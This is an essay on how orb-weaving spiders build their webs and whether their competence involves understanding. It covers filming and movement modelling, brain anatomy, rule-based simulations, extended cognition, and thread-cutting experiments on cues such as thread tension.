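# Spider Web-Building and Competence Without Explicit Understanding

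## How an orb web is built and why it raises a question about knowledge

An orb web is a flat, wheel-shaped net that many spiders use to catch flying insects. The garden cross spider, *Araneus diadematus*, builds one in an hour or two, mostly by touch, and usually replaces it the next night. Nothing suggests that the spider could explain why a net of this shape catches flies. Yet the web suits its purpose in ways that biologists needed some effort to work out, and people have argued since antiquity about what this implies about the spider's mind.

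### The finished web

The middle of the web is the hub, where the spider often waits. Straight threads, the radii, run out from the hub to the frame, a rough polygon of outer threads, and anchor threads tie the frame to twigs or walls. Across the radii winds the sticky spiral, a closely spaced thread that holds the prey. (Many papers call it the capture spiral.)

The zoologist Zschokke, in *Form and function of the orb-web* (2002), traced nearly all of this to the problem of catching insects with very little silk. A flat net covers the most area for a given amount of thread. An upright one crosses the path of insects that fly more or less level, and if an insect struggles free and drops, the lower part of the net may catch it again. The threads have to be thin and few, because insects avoid a trap they can see. An insect that hits the net must neither break through nor bounce off, so the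 spider uses two kinds of silk. Stiff radii stop the insect, and stretchy, sticky thread absorbs its struggles. Because the radii all meet at the hub, they also carry the insect's vibrations straight to the spider.

Some of the finer features have similar explanations. The radii spread apart towards the edge, so they stop prey less well there. The loops of the sticky spiral, which hold the prey, are also further apart there, which keeps stopping and holding roughly in balance. More of the web lies below the hub than above it because spiders run faster downhill. Mulder, Wilkins and colleagues (2021) also give this explanation in *Dynamic environments do not appear to constrain spider web building behaviour*. Secondary frame threads, which run between other frame threads, keep the radii from pulling directly on the anchors and give the web some flexibility in wind. Railway engineers hang the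 overhead wires of high-speed lines in much the same way.

The web is not perfect. Concentric circles would match the ideal trap better than a spiral does, but a spiral is more efficient to lay. The most uneven angles between radii tend to occur around the last ones the spider put in, where the earlier radii had left it little choice. Zschokke used all this to argue that if function explains the shape, then the shape is poor evidence that orb webs evolved only once. A zoologist can give a good explanation of why an orb web works, but whether any part of that explanation plays a role in the spider's building is a separate question.

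### The order of building

Much of the detail about the messy opening moves comes from Zschokke's *Early stages of orb web construction in Araneus diadematus Clerck* (1996), a camera study of garden cross spiders building in small laboratory frames. Outdoors, a spider crosses an open gap by letting a thread drift on the wind until it snags on something. In the still air of the laboratory, a spider instead fixed a thread to the top of one post, walked down, along the bottom and up the other post, and pulled the thread tight.

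The spider then explores, always trailing a thread. It shifts some earlier threads, removes others, and sometimes stops for hours. Eventually several threads, usually four to seven, meet at one point, called a provisional hub or proto-hub. Zschokke could find no order in the route that led to this hub, but the individual steps were regular. In 31 of 34 cases, the spider laid a provisional radius by one of six variants of a single pattern. It might walk to the support along existing threads, drop to it, or swing on its own thread until it hit something. The order in which it used the variants looked random.

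The distance a spider walks while exploring can vary widely. One spider covered 7.28 metres on one day and 63.21 metres on the next. When Zschokke gave spiders a more complicated support, with six cross-bars instead of one, the median distance for exploration rose from 5.61 to 27.60 metres. The median for building the web proper barely changed (13.64 metres against 14.37, a difference that was not statistically significant). The complexity of the support therefore seems to affect the search for a workable starting point far more than the building that follows.

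The next stage begins with the frame and the first lasting radius. The spider lays a thread along the top of the future web, moves the hub to its final position, and joins the two. It tightens the top thread while sitting in the middle of it, so it must also lift its own weight, although pulling from one end would take much less force. Zschokke guessed that the middle position gives better control.

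From here the behaviour is much more predictable. To add a frame thread, the spider walks out along a radius, attaches a line, carries it back through the hub and out along the next radius down, and fixes the other end there. To add a radius without a frame thread, it walks out along an existing radius, takes a few steps down the frame, attaches a line and returns to the hub. On the way back it reels up the line it has just laid and replaces it with the permanent one, and the reeled-up silk ends up as fluffy white balls at the hub. Nearly every new radius goes directly below an existing one, and the overall order appears to keep the forces on the hub balanced.

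Between trips the spider circles the hub to find the next gap. When no gap is left, it keeps circling, forming the hub's mesh of small loops. Without pausing, it then widens its circles outward from the hub to lay the temporary spiral, a wide, non-sticky spiral that many papers call the auxiliary spiral. In *Spider webs inspiring soft robotics*, Vollrath and Krink (2020) describe it as scaffolding that stiffens the structure during construction.

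The spider lays the sticky spiral last, working from the edge inward. In Zschokke and Vollrath (1995), *Web construction patterns in a range of orb weaving spiders (Araneae)*, the garden cross spider reversed direction between the temporary spiral and the sticky one in 30 of 32 recordings. It then kept close to one loop of the temporary spiral while it laid several sticky loops, broke that temporary loop, and moved in to the next. By the end the temporary spiral is gone, although some spiders of the genus *Nephila* leave it in place. The spider then waits at the hub.

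Most spiders in the garden cross spider's family, the Araneidae, need about an hour to build a web, according to Zschokke and Vollrath, and *Nephila* may need four. The longest normal build that Mulder and colleagues filmed took a little under two hours. In *Spider Webs* (2020), Eberhard describes one spider that makes more than three precisely spaced attachments a second for up to fifteen minutes, or roughly 2,700 in one run.

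Even very large webs can be built fairly quickly. Darwin's bark spider, of Madagascar, hangs webs up to almost two metres across over rivers and lakes. Gregorič, Agnarsson and colleagues (2011), in *How Did the Spider Cross the River?*, timed it at 3 to 9 minutes for the radii and 22 to 64 minutes for the spirals, although getting a first line across the water could take well over two hours. The spider barely explores the site. Gregorič and colleagues suggest that this is because the open air above water has no obstacles to explore, which fits the laboratory result with the cross-bars.

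A garden cross spider that stays at the same site eats its old web, recycles the silk and reuses much of the frame, so it seldom has to start from nothing. Zschokke thinks this is one reason why natural selection never streamlined the first stage of building. Zschokke's other reason is that no fixed routine could cope with every arrangement of twigs.

### Building by touch

Vollrath and Krink explain that nearly all web spiders rely mainly on touch and vibration, together with a sense of where each leg is and some memory of the path already walked. In the garden cross spider, the two front pairs of legs find threads and measure distances, the third pair holds on, and the fourth helps the spinnerets place the silk. Gregorič and colleagues watched bark spiders tap with the outer front leg to find each spot to attach the sticky spiral.

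Besides touch, the spider uses gravity to sense which way is down. In orbit, where it cannot do this, spiders orient their webs by light, as Inside Science's *Choreographed Web-Building Routines Showcase Spiders’ Architect Tendencies* (2021) mentions. The spiders in *Spiders in space* still went through the stages in the usual order. Here, a cue means anything the spider senses or retains that changes what it does next. Eberhard counts up to sixteen cues used in the decisions that shape an orb.

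A spider that builds this way has only a few threads within reach at any moment, but this does not show that it has no idea of the whole. The Inside Science article contrasts spiders with human architects and describes the spiders as starting "without the final plan in mind". This is the journalist's interpretation. The research behind the article catalogued the leg movements that make up each stage, and a list of movements cannot by itself show whether the spider has a plan.

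### Two ancient answers

The web has a purpose in the sense that it catches insects and the spider depends on it to survive. Must the spider then have that purpose in mind?

Aristotle, in the fourth century BC, thought not. In the *Physics* (book II, chapter 8) he writes that animals make things "neither by art nor after inquiry or deliberation", and mentions that people were already debating whether spiders and ants work by intelligence or by something else. His argument runs through regularity. Whatever happens always or nearly always in the same way is no coincidence, and what is no coincidence must be for an end. Webs and swallows' nests are for an end, therefore, but so are the leaves that shade a plant's fruit, and nobody supposes that a plant thinks about shade. Purpose does not require a deliberator. (Elsewhere in *The Complete Aristotle*, in a passage on the habits of spiders, he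 adds that they can spin webs from birth.)

Aristotle also considers a rival account in which the parts of animals came together by accident and only the combinations that happened to fit survived. He rejects it because he thinks accidents do not produce regular results. Modern biology is closer to the rival account, because inheritance lets the lucky variants become the regular ones. The idea that something can have a purpose without deliberation still holds, and is if anything easier to defend.

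Some four centuries later, in *On Instinct in Animals*, the 121st of his letters to Lucilius, Seneca wrote of the spider's skill, "This art is born, not taught." He argued that the arts people have to learn produce uneven results, whereas spiders are all equally skilled and their webs equally fine. He was wrong about this uniformity, since webs differ with the site and the builder, and older spiders tend to make more irregular ones.

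In the letter, Seneca does credit animals with a kind of understanding that needs no words. "Nature is easier to understand than to explain," he writes, and a child who could not define its own bodily constitution still has a feeling for it. He argues that young animals must understand what is dangerous to them, because "even if you add understanding, they will act no more adequately". But if adding understanding would not change what an animal does, then its behavior is no evidence that it understands. Much of the later dispute is about whether there are situations in which understanding *would* make a difference, and what spiders do in them.

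### Four claims about the builder

Someone who watches a spider build a web may well say that the spider knows what it is doing. This can mean that the spider builds well, that it follows rules, that it knows how to build, or that it understands why the web works. People often shift between these claims, but each needs different evidence.

Saying that a spider builds well is a claim about its competence, the ability to do a task reliably across a range of conditions. A cyclist who stays upright on gravel, in a crosswind and on a borrowed bicycle is competent, whether or not she can explain how she balances. Spiders build working webs in a range of sites, which is strong evidence that they are competent.

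The word "rule" is less clear. Biologists use it freely, as when Vollrath and Krink write of the "inherited rules" behind the web. Here, a building rule is a regular relation between cues and building actions, whether or not the animal represents it. In the weakest sense, to follow a rule is only to conform to it, which means behaving as the rule describes, whatever produces the behaviour. A dropped ball conforms to the law of falling bodies in this sense. Biologists who say that spiders follow rules usually also mean that something in the animal responds to the cues and brings about the action. A good fit between rule and web is not enough to establish this.

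Whether the spider knows how to build a web depends partly on facts about the spider and partly on what counts as knowing how, about which philosophers have competing theories. Some of the disagreement would remain even if we knew every fact about spiders.

Understanding is a grasp of why something works, and people show it when they handle changed conditions for the right reason. For example, a cook who has run out of baking powder understands something about baking if she uses baking soda and lemon juice instead because the soda needs an acid to give off gas. Her understanding is explicit if she can also state that reason or otherwise bring it to mind. Another cook who makes the same swap only because a recipe card lists it may bake an equally good cake without understanding why the swap works.

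Photographs of finished webs can show that spiders build well, but they cannot show which rules the spiders follow. Zschokke and Vollrath, in *Unfreezing the behaviour of two orb spiders*, found two species that build webs of similar geometry using different movements. A claim about rules therefore needs records of the building itself and experiments that change a cue partway through. Claims about knowing how and understanding why also need rearing studies to investigate where the skill comes from, altered webs to test how the spider copes with abnormal conditions, and philosophical argument to clarify what "knowing" and "understanding" mean.

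## Recording spiders at work and simulating their rules

### Filming in the dark

Andrew Gordus's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University has made some of the most detailed records of spiders building webs. In *Uloborus diversus web-making*, Corver, Wilkerson and colleagues (2021) studied the hackled orb weaver *Uloborus diversus*, which is a few millimetres across and lives in the United States and Mexico. It builds in the same main stages as the garden cross spider, but its sticky spiral is made of dry, woolly silk.

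The spiders built at night in a plexiglass box, under a camera and infrared light, which neither people nor spiders can see. Yale Scientific's *The Precise Choreography of Nature's Master Weavers* (2022) describes two earlier attempts that failed. The spiders refused to build under red light. When the team put infrared dye on the spiders' legs to make the legs easier to track, the spiders spent their time trying to remove it, and some ended up dangling from their own webs.

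The team therefore left the spiders unmarked and tracked them with software. They labeled the legs by hand in several thousand frames, then trained neural networks (programs that learn from examples) to find the same points in millions of others. According to ScienceAlert, they recorded six spiders building 21 webs and tracked 26 points on each spider, three on each leg plus the front and rear ends of the body.

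Corver and colleagues then turned these positions into a list of movements, using a program that groups similar movements without predefined categories. They displayed the results with t-SNE, a technique that draws a flat map on which similar movements lie close together, as Corver explained to Jakati (2021) in *Hopkins lab unravels the secrets of the spider web*. The movements included walking, moving the left or right legs, and pulling silk quickly or slowly.

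Spiders used much the same movements in every stage, but in different proportions and orders. *The orb weaver's step by step guide*, a summary of the study, gives some examples. Spiders paused most while building the proto-web, the tangle of exploratory threads that comes first. Leg sweeps were more common during the sticky spiral, when fast pulls of silk could follow many different movements. Slow pulls were more common while the spider was laying radii.

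### Guessing the stage from the movements

Corver and colleagues then used a hierarchical hidden Markov model to test whether these differences were large enough to reveal the stage of building from the movements alone. A simple Markov model is a table of probabilities for what comes next, given what is happening now. After a leg sweep, for example, there might be one probability of a fast pull and another of a pause. A *hidden* Markov model adds a state that the observer cannot see, here the stage of building, which determines which table applies. The model is hierarchical because it has two levels, with slow changes between stages and quick changes between movements within a stage. Given a series of movements, it infers the stages that most probably produced them.

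This can work even when the stages look similar, because small differences add up over repeated movements. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fast pull follows a leg sweep 60% of the time in one stage and 20% of the time in another. Each time this happens, the odds of the first stage relative to the second triple. After three times, they are 27 times as high, if the rest of the movements fit both stages equally well.

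Without information about the spider's position on the web, the model identified the temporary spiral and the sticky spiral well but did not reliably distinguish the proto-web from the radii. The researchers concluded that spiders move in similar ways in these last two stages, and that the results look different because the movements take place in different parts of the web. A spider laying radii walks straight from the hub to the edge and back, so its path identifies the stage even though its leg movements do not. ScienceAlert's statement that a leg's position is enough to predict which part of the web the spider is building is too strong, because the model needed whole sequences of movements and still mixed up two of the four stages.

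The spiders did not always go through the stages in the usual order. Gordus told Yale Scientific that he was surprised by "how frequently the spider could go back and try a prior phase over again", although he gave no figure. The sequences of movements within a stage were largely the same whether or not the spider had reached that stage in the usual order. This suggests that the stages are routines a spider can restart when needed, rather than parts of a fixed sequence that can only run from beginning to end.

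It is less clear what makes a spider return to an earlier stage. Gordus thinks that spiders constantly assess the web against an "internal goal", and Yale Scientific suggests that they may be trying to copy internal models of their webs. The recordings do not settle whether they do, because a spider that simply went back to laying radii whenever it felt a wide gap between two threads would also return to an earlier stage. Better evidence for an internal model would be a spider that goes back to fix a fault it cannot detect from anything it currently feels.

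In a press release quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Using Night Vision and A.I., Scientists Recorded Spiders' Entire Choreography*, Gordus said that the spiders all use the same rules, "which confirms the rules are encoded in their brains". The brain is surely involved, but the similarity in how the six spiders move could come partly from their similar legs and the webs they stand on. Finding the rules requires knowing what the spider feels just before it acts. In *Sensorimotor transformations underlying spider web-making*, Corver and Gordus describe recording the contacts between spider and web to identify the cues that trigger each action.

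### How much brain does it take?

The spider carries out these rules, whatever they are, with a very small brain. In the abstract of a talk listed by the seminar site World Wide (2020), Gordus estimated that *U. diversus* has about 100,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion.

In *A three-dimensional immunofluorescence atlas of the brain of the hackled-orb weaver spider*, Artiushin, Corver and Gordus (2026) stained whole brains to show the junctions between neurons, averaged six of the brains into a standard brain, and added stains for chemical signals such as serotonin. The atlas includes the arcuate body, a crescent-shaped region that researchers have found in every spider whose brain they have examined closely. It also includes two regions that earlier work on spiders had not clearly described. One is a pair of ovals near the midline, which the team named the tonsillar neuropil,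 and the other is a band that looks like the protocerebral bridge, a part of the insect brain.

Together, these regions might be a spider's version of the central complex. In insects, the central complex combines the direction the animal is facing, its speed and the remembered direction of its goal, which helps it with tasks such as finding the way home. An orb weaver could use the same information to find its way around the web in the dark. In flies, a row of column-like segments tracks which way the fly is facing. The arcuate body may have thousands of such columns, so a spider's sense of direction on the web could be much finer than a fly's.

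This is still speculation based on anatomy, as Artiushin and colleagues acknowledge. Their stains could not show how the regions connect, and a map of a dead brain cannot show what neurons do while a spider builds. If they are right, the spider represents its heading and perhaps its position. It could do that without representing the design of the web, and certainly without representing why the design works.

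Researchers have also studied how much brain web-building needs by looking at very small spiders. Quesada-Hidalgo, Eberhard and Barrantes (2021), in *Complex behavioral plasticity is not reduced in spiderlings with miniature brains*, worked with *Leucauge argyra*, an orb weaver whose adult females weigh about 80 milligrams and whose smallest spiderlings weigh about 0.1 milligrams. Earlier studies had found that tiny spiders space their sticky loops as consistently as large ones do, but spacing loops evenly may be easy. So the team made the task harder by putting the spiderlings in small cylinders.

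Adults in cramped spaces change many features of their webs at once. They put the sticky loops closer together, lay fewer radii and frame threads, and attach more of the radii directly to the walls. In cylinders 9 to 24 millimetres wide, the spiderlings made all of these changes too. The researchers compared 17 features of the webs. Only one of them, the area that the sticky spiral covered, changed with the size of the web in a significantly different way in spiderlings than in adults. The spiderlings' adjustments were also no less precise, judging by how far individual webs strayed from the overall trend. (There was a limit, however. In cylinders 5 millimetres wide, only two spiderlings built anything resembling an orb, and neither finished it.)

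This result leaves open how many neurons web-building requires. Quesada-Hidalgo and colleagues roughly estimate that spiderlings may have about as many neurons as adults, because their neurons are smaller and their brains take up more of their bodies. In the young of another genus, *Mysmena*, the brain even extends into the legs, R&D World reports. The result could therefore mean that building a web is easy, or that it is demanding enough for tiny spiders to keep all their neurons even though these fill so much of their bodies.

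Small size seems to affect memory in at least one case. Quesada-Hidalgo and colleagues mention an earlier study in which small spiderlings of the cellar spider *Pholcus phalangioides* appeared worse at remembering prey they had lost. A spider building a web may manage with less memory, because much of what it needs to know about its earlier work is still in the web.

### Programs that build webs

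Recordings show what a spider does, but a theory about its rules should also be able to produce a web. Vollrath, in *Untangling the spider's web*, argued that models of these rules might explain more than descriptions of webs or behaviour. Researchers write a set of building rules into a program and compare the webs it produces with real ones. Eberhard wrote an early program of this kind in the 1960s, and Gotts and Vollrath modelled the garden cross spider in the early 1990s.

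Krink and Vollrath combined building rules with simulated evolution in *Analysing Spider Web-building Behaviour with Rule-based Simulations and Genetic Algorithms* (1997). Their later virtual spider, *Theseus*, is modelled on the garden cross spider. In each cycle, it moves along a flat network of rigid threads and then attaches or removes a thread. Each of its rules pairs a condition with an action, and in every cycle the program checks all the conditions and carries out the actions of the rules that apply.

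Vollrath and Krink explain that the information relevant to building the sticky spiral is mostly local. It includes the positions of the radii and the temporary spiral, and the distance to the previous sticky loop. The virtual spider uses the direction of gravity to work out roughly where on the web it is. The rules use these cues to determine where the next attachment goes, and that attachment becomes a cue for later ones. Biologists call this stigmergy, a process in which the results of earlier work guide the next step, so the builder does not have to keep track of the whole job.

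A garden cross spider can regrow a lost leg, but the new leg is shorter, and the spider uses its front legs to measure distances. Real spiders with regrown front legs build webs that work but have a less regular sticky spiral. Krink and Vollrath tried to reproduce this in *A virtual robot to model the use of regenerated legs*. Their first model failed because it built the web of an uninjured spider, so they observed real spiders again. They realised that they had modelled where the legs are but left out something about how they are held.

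In the comparison that Vollrath and Krink describe, the virtual spider's two front legs on one side were about half their normal length. Like the real spiders, it built a working web with a less regular sticky spiral. This is better evidence for the rules than a match with ordinary webs, since many sets of rules might produce an ordinary web. The evidence would be stronger still if the model had predicted the irregular webs before its makers knew it needed fixing.

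A second version of the program, *Theseus EVO*, shows how such rules could become well suited to catching prey. Each virtual spider carries its rules in simulated genes. It loses energy for the silk and time it uses in building, gains energy from the prey it catches, and has more offspring if it does well. Mutation and recombination change the rules slightly in the next generation. In one run of 200 generations, small prey were common and tended to hit the web below the hub, and the population evolved asymmetric webs. The rules improved because spiders with worse ones left fewer offspring, without any spider having to work out where the prey were coming from.

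### A worked example

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how a spider could correct a fault in its web without knowing what the web should look like.

Suppose a spider is laying the sticky spiral from the edge inward and wants 3 millimetres between loops. On four neighbouring radii, the last loop lies 60, 60, 62 and 60 millimetres from the hub, so it bulges outward on the third radius. The simplest rule is to feel for the last loop and attach the new one 3 millimetres further in. This copies the bulge into every later loop.

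Now suppose the spider also takes into account its attachment on the previous radius. It works out the same position as before, then aims for the average of that position and the previous attachment's distance from the hub. If its last attachment before reaching the first radius was at 57 millimetres, the results are as follows.

| Distance from the hub (mm) | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Radius 4 |
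|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last loop | 60 | 60 | 62 | 60 |
| New loop: last loop minus 3 | 57 | 57 | 59 | 57 |
| New loop: average with the previous attachment | 57 | 57 | 58 | 57.5 |

On the third radius, for instance, the last loop minus 3 is 59, the previous attachment was at 57, and the average is 58. The bulge has shrunk from 2 millimetres to 1, although half a millimetre has spread to the fourth radius. If the spider does the same on the next loop, the attachments are at 54, 54, 54.5 and 54.5, so the largest error is half a millimetre.

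The rule uses only two distances at a time. It contains no information about roundness, the number of loops, or the shape of the finished web. Yet the web gets rounder as the spider follows it, and an observer might conclude that the spider had noticed the bulge and was fixing it. An orderly web, or even the repair of a fault, is therefore not enough to show that the builder has a plan of the web.

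### Why a working program does not show how the spider builds

The same example shows why we should be careful about the opposite conclusion. Suppose another spider does plan the new loop as a circle 57 millimetres from the hub, but corrects errors cautiously, by going halfway between the planned position and the position 3 millimetres inside the last loop. It will put its attachments at 57, 57, 58 and 57. These positions differ from those of the spider without a plan only on the fourth radius, by half a millimetre. Ordinary irregularities in a real web could easily hide a difference that small.

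If a program builds realistic webs, its rules are sufficient to produce such webs, at least in the simulated world. Real spiders may use different rules, because quite different rules can give nearly the same result. But the program does refute the argument that a web is so regular that its builder must have a picture of it in mind.

The geometry of the web makes it especially hard to tell which rules a spider uses, because many of the things a spider might measure change together in a regular web. As the spider moves inward, for example, both the distance to the hub and the gaps between neighbouring radii shrink. A rule that uses one of these cues may therefore fit finished webs about as well as a rule that uses the other. Photographs also do not show some cues, such as a thread's tension or vibration. *Theseus* walks on rigid threads, so even a perfect match between its webs and real ones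 would not show that real spiders ignore tension.

Researchers can distinguish such rules by finding a situation in which they give different results. In the invented example, an experimenter could move part of the last loop by much more than 2 millimetres and then look at the attachments just after the bulge. A spider using the averaging rule would carry some of the error onto the next radius, while the spider with the plan would not. Experimenters can create such situations for real spiders by cutting threads partway through building.

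### Is the web part of the spider's mind?

In these simulations, the unfinished web provides some of the information that the spider might otherwise have to remember. The spider need not remember where it put the last loop if it can touch it with a leg. Japyassú and Laland (2017), in *Extended spider cognition*, go further and argue that the web is literally part of the spider's cognitive system. They draw on a broader debate about whether thinking can extend outside the body. A common example is a man with a poor memory who writes everything down in a notebook and always consults it. On the view that thinking can extend this way, the notebook is part of his memory in much the same way that a part of his brain would be.

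Japyassú and Laland argue that a small predator could benefit a great deal from letting its body or surroundings process information, because this makes fewer demands on its brain. They do not claim that spiders need this help because they are stupid, and they review evidence that spiders can learn in many ways and even have some sense of number.

Critics worry that the mind might then extend to everything, a problem they call "cognitive bloat". Sunlight affects what a lizard does, for example, but it would be odd to call the sun part of the lizard's mind. Japyassú and Laland try to avoid this problem with a test called mutual manipulability. *The PROUST hypothesis*, a paper on smell and cognition, explains that to pass the test, altering the object must affect what goes on in the animal's mind, and a change in the animal's mind must affect the object. The sun fails the test because nothing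 the lizard thinks affects it.

Thread tension shows how a web could pass this test. Suppose a hungry spider tightens its radii and then responds to smaller insects, because tighter threads carry their vibrations better. Suppose also that a well-fed spider starts responding to small insects when an experimenter tightens its threads. Then the spider's state affects the web, and the web affects what the spider pays attention to. Building is similar, since each attachment depends on the web so far and also changes it. Japyassú and Laland conclude that the threads and their arrangement are integral parts of the spider's cognitive system.

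The main objection is that being causally coupled to a system is different from being part of it. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have pressed this point against extended cognition in general. An orb weaver and its web can be closely coupled. *Dynamic vibration-driven feedback shapes predator–prey interactions in an orb-weaving spider* reports that spiders catching prey shake about 10 times a second, which closely matches a resonance frequency that the researchers found in separate recordings made from above. But a father pushing his daughter on a swing also matches his pushes to its natural rhythm, and each push depends on how the swing came back, yet we would not usually say that the swing is part of his mind.

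The mutual manipulability test does not seem to answer this objection, because it requires only causal influence in both directions. A struggling fly would also pass, because its movements affect what the spider attends to and the spider's decisions affect the fly. Defenders of the extended view could reply that the web, unlike the fly, is always there when the spider needs it and carries information in an organised way. This distinction is reasonable, but a good tool can also be reliable and carry information, so they would still need to explain why these features make the web part of the spider's mind and not just a tool.

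The evidence therefore supports the claim that spiders rely on their webs for information much better than it supports the claim that webs are parts of spiders' minds. If the second claim were true, we would credit the spider together with its web, rather than the spider alone, with remembering the last loop. That would not mean that either the spider or the combined system understands why evenly spaced loops catch flies, since the position of a thread can guide the next attachment without anything in the silk or the brain representing that reason.

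## Changing the web, the body and the brain during building

Experimenters separate cues that normally change together by altering one of them while the spider is building. If the spider then attaches its next thread in a different place, it was using that cue or something that changed along with it. The second possibility is a constant problem, because cutting one thread also slackens others and can make part of the web sag.

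### Cutting threads

Hingston, a medical officer, described the best-known web-cutting experiment in *A Naturalist in Himalaya*, a record of his observations from 1914 to 1916. While a spider was laying its sticky spiral, he removed a piece of the most recent loop. When the spider next came round, it attached the new loop further out than usual on the radius where the piece was missing, and in the normal place on the radii to either side.

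The simplest rule in the invented example above would produce this. If the last loop is gone, the spider will touch the loop before it, and a fixed step inward from there ends where the missing loop was. Hingston's drawing shows a shift of about that size. Eberhard and Barrantes, in *Cues guiding uloborid construction behavior support orb web monophyly*, think the drawing probably exaggerates the shift, although later researchers found the same kind of shift in spiders from three families. A smaller shift would make sense if the last loop is only one of several cues, and the others keep the attachment closer to its normal place.

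The same shift can happen without cutting. *Zosis geniculata*, which belongs to the same family as *Uloborus diversus*, sometimes turns back while laying the sticky spiral, leaving a loop that stops at one radius. When the spider later reaches this radius from one side, its outer front leg misses the loop, as if someone had cut it. When it comes from the other side, the leg touches the loop. Eberhard and Barrantes found that the spiders attached the next loop further out when the leg missed the earlier one and in the usual place when the leg touched it. Nobody had touched the web, so clumsy cutting is unlikely to explain the shift.

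Eberhard and Hesselberg (2012) demonstrated a second cue by removing several neighbouring segments of the temporary spiral's outermost loop. This left a wider gap than usual between the last sticky loop and the temporary spiral. Spiders crossing the damaged stretch attached the sticky thread further in. This inward shift shrank from radius to radius as they neared the far side, although the temporary spiral was still missing there.

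Eberhard, in *Confirmation that tension-dependent cues do not guide sticky spiral construction* (2025), attributes this fading to short-term memory. A wide gap stands out after a series of narrow ones, but not after three other wide ones. This is memory in the modest sense that some trace of the last few radii, perhaps in the brain or only in the sense organs, changes how the spider responds to the next one.

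Cutting the temporary spiral can also make the two cues conflict, since the last sticky loop is where it should be but the temporary spiral is not. One cue can then override another. Eberhard and Hesselberg ask in their subtitle whether the spiders have "lapses in attention" to one set of cues because those cues conflict with the others.

Other influences, such as a spider's supply of sticky silk, are not tied to a particular spot on the web. Eberhard and Barrantes describe an earlier experiment in which the experimenter removed webs after the spiders had laid all the dry threads but before they had started on the sticky ones. These spiders still had their sticky silk, and the replacement webs they built a few hours later were larger and had more closely spaced loops than those of spiders that had already used up silk on a complete spiral.

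Eberhard estimates that the spider uses between ten and sixteen cues for each attachment of the sticky spiral. It senses some of them afresh at each radius, such as the position of nearby threads and the distance it has just walked. Others are more like settings, including its weight, recent meals and silk supply, the humidity, and the wind on previous days. A rule with this many variables is far more complicated than the averaging rule in the invented example.

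### Does the spider measure tension?

Many researchers had suspected that spiders use the tension of the radii as a cue. A spider can feel how tight a thread is, how far it stretches and how it vibrates, and could use any of these to get information about things out of reach. For example, *Micrathena duodecimspinosa*, a Central American orb weaver, puts its sticky loops closer together as it works inward. It never comes close to the hub while doing this, so it must use some other cue to judge the distance, and tension was a natural candidate.

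Some earlier experiments had suggested that tension does not matter, but the evidence for two species came from a single web each. The larger experiments covered only the outermost one or two loops, where spiders may use different cues. Eberhard therefore watched adult female *Micrathena* building webs in the field in Costa Rica and cut dry threads with fine scissors while the spiders were laying the sticky spiral. The spiders usually paused for less than a minute and carried on. Eberhard later dusted the finished webs with white powder, photographed them, and compared the four gaps between loops just before the cut with the four just after it.

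| | Webs | Threads cut | Expected change in tension | Spacing in the same web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 31 | Four or five neighbouring radii, near the hub | Sharp drop on the cut radii, some increase on their neighbours | One of 20 comparisons significant |
| Experiment 2 | 11 | Three or four neighbouring radii, near the frame | Moderate drop on the opposite side of the web | No significant difference |
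| Experiment 3 | 11 | Threads in the middle of the hub | Smaller drop on all radii | No significant difference |

The only significant result in the first experiment was a narrower second gap on radii that the cuts had probably tightened a little. The first, third and fourth gaps on the same radii did not change. Twenty comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive by chance, so this is weak evidence of an effect. Eberhard also looked for the kind of gradual adjustment that followed cuts to the temporary spiral, but none of those 28 comparisons was significant.

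The third experiment shows why comparisons within a web are useful. After the hub was cut, the next gap was narrower than the one before it in 64% of the webs. The gaps had been narrowing about as often before the cut (in 67% of comparisons), because loops normally get closer together towards the hub. The narrowing after the cut is therefore not evidence of an effect of tension.

Pooling the results across webs revealed a few more differences, but they were not consistent. Eberhard concludes that tension does not seem to guide the spacing, because the spider's own weight would distort any measurement of it. A 48-milligram garden cross spider pulls down on its web with a force of about 471 micronewtons, while the radii of an empty web have tensions of only 60 to 255 micronewtons. The spider's weight also tightens the threads above it and slackens those below, so the error changes as it moves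 around the web. Correcting for this would be more complicated than feeling for the last loop.

The explanation is plausible, but it also weakens the experiments. If the spider's weight masks the natural differences in tension, it may also have masked some of the experimental ones, which Eberhard did not measure directly. The spiders might have failed to respond because they felt little change. Eberhard acknowledges this, and also acknowledges that the photographs could not show the distance to the temporary spiral, which is known to matter.

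An accident provided a much more drastic test. After Eberhard jarred one web and cut its hub, the spider broke a main frame thread, which collapsed the whole left side and left at least ten radii completely slack. The spider still laid many evenly spaced loops across them, although it slowed down each time and the damaged part sagged deeply under its weight. This is only one web, but it is hard to see how a spider that relied on tension could have spaced the loops evenly.

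The conclusion applies only to the sticky spiral. Before *U. diversus* adds a band of silk to its finished web, it sits at the hub and repeatedly jerks the radii with its front legs, gradually narrowing its search to one short radius. It appears to choose by how much each radius stretches. Meanwhile, its back legs hold most of its weight on the dense mesh of the hub, so this interferes less with the measurement.

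### Moving the frame

In the wild, branches sway while a spider builds between them, and this changes the tension of every thread. Mulder and colleagues imitated this by having garden cross spiders build in frames with flexible corners. A motor pushed the bottom of the frame about 10 centimetres from side to side, taking about 20 seconds for each cycle. Each spider had to build on five days, three with the frame still and two with it moving.

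The researchers expected the spiders to take longer, spend more of their time on the supporting threads, walk a more winding path and alter their webs as they do in wind. They found no significant effect on any of these. Spiders may average out rapid changes in what they feel, so that a thread alternating between tight and slack does not disrupt their building. The fading response to a missing temporary spiral suggests that spiders do carry information from one attachment to the next. But if Eberhard is right, spiders do not use tension to space their loops, so there may be nothing for them to average.

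The experiment is better evidence that some spiders can build in a moving frame than that movement makes no difference. Mulder and colleagues tested 26 spiders over 11 months, and only five completed all five days. They note that these were probably the most robust builders. The spiders would not build when the frame moved faster, as real branches often do. Movement may also have had an effect at the slower speed, since the sticky spiral tended to cover a smaller area in moving frames. This difference met the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.02), but not the stricter one the researchers used because they were testing six features of the web.

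### Taking away gravity

Experimenters can change the direction of gravity relative to a web by turning the web. If they quickly turn a half-built web by 90 or 180 degrees, some features of the part built afterwards follow the new direction of gravity and others follow the web's original orientation. If they lay a garden cross spider's web flat once the temporary spiral is finished, the spider makes a rounder and more symmetrical sticky spiral. Gravity therefore affects building both directly and through the threads already laid.

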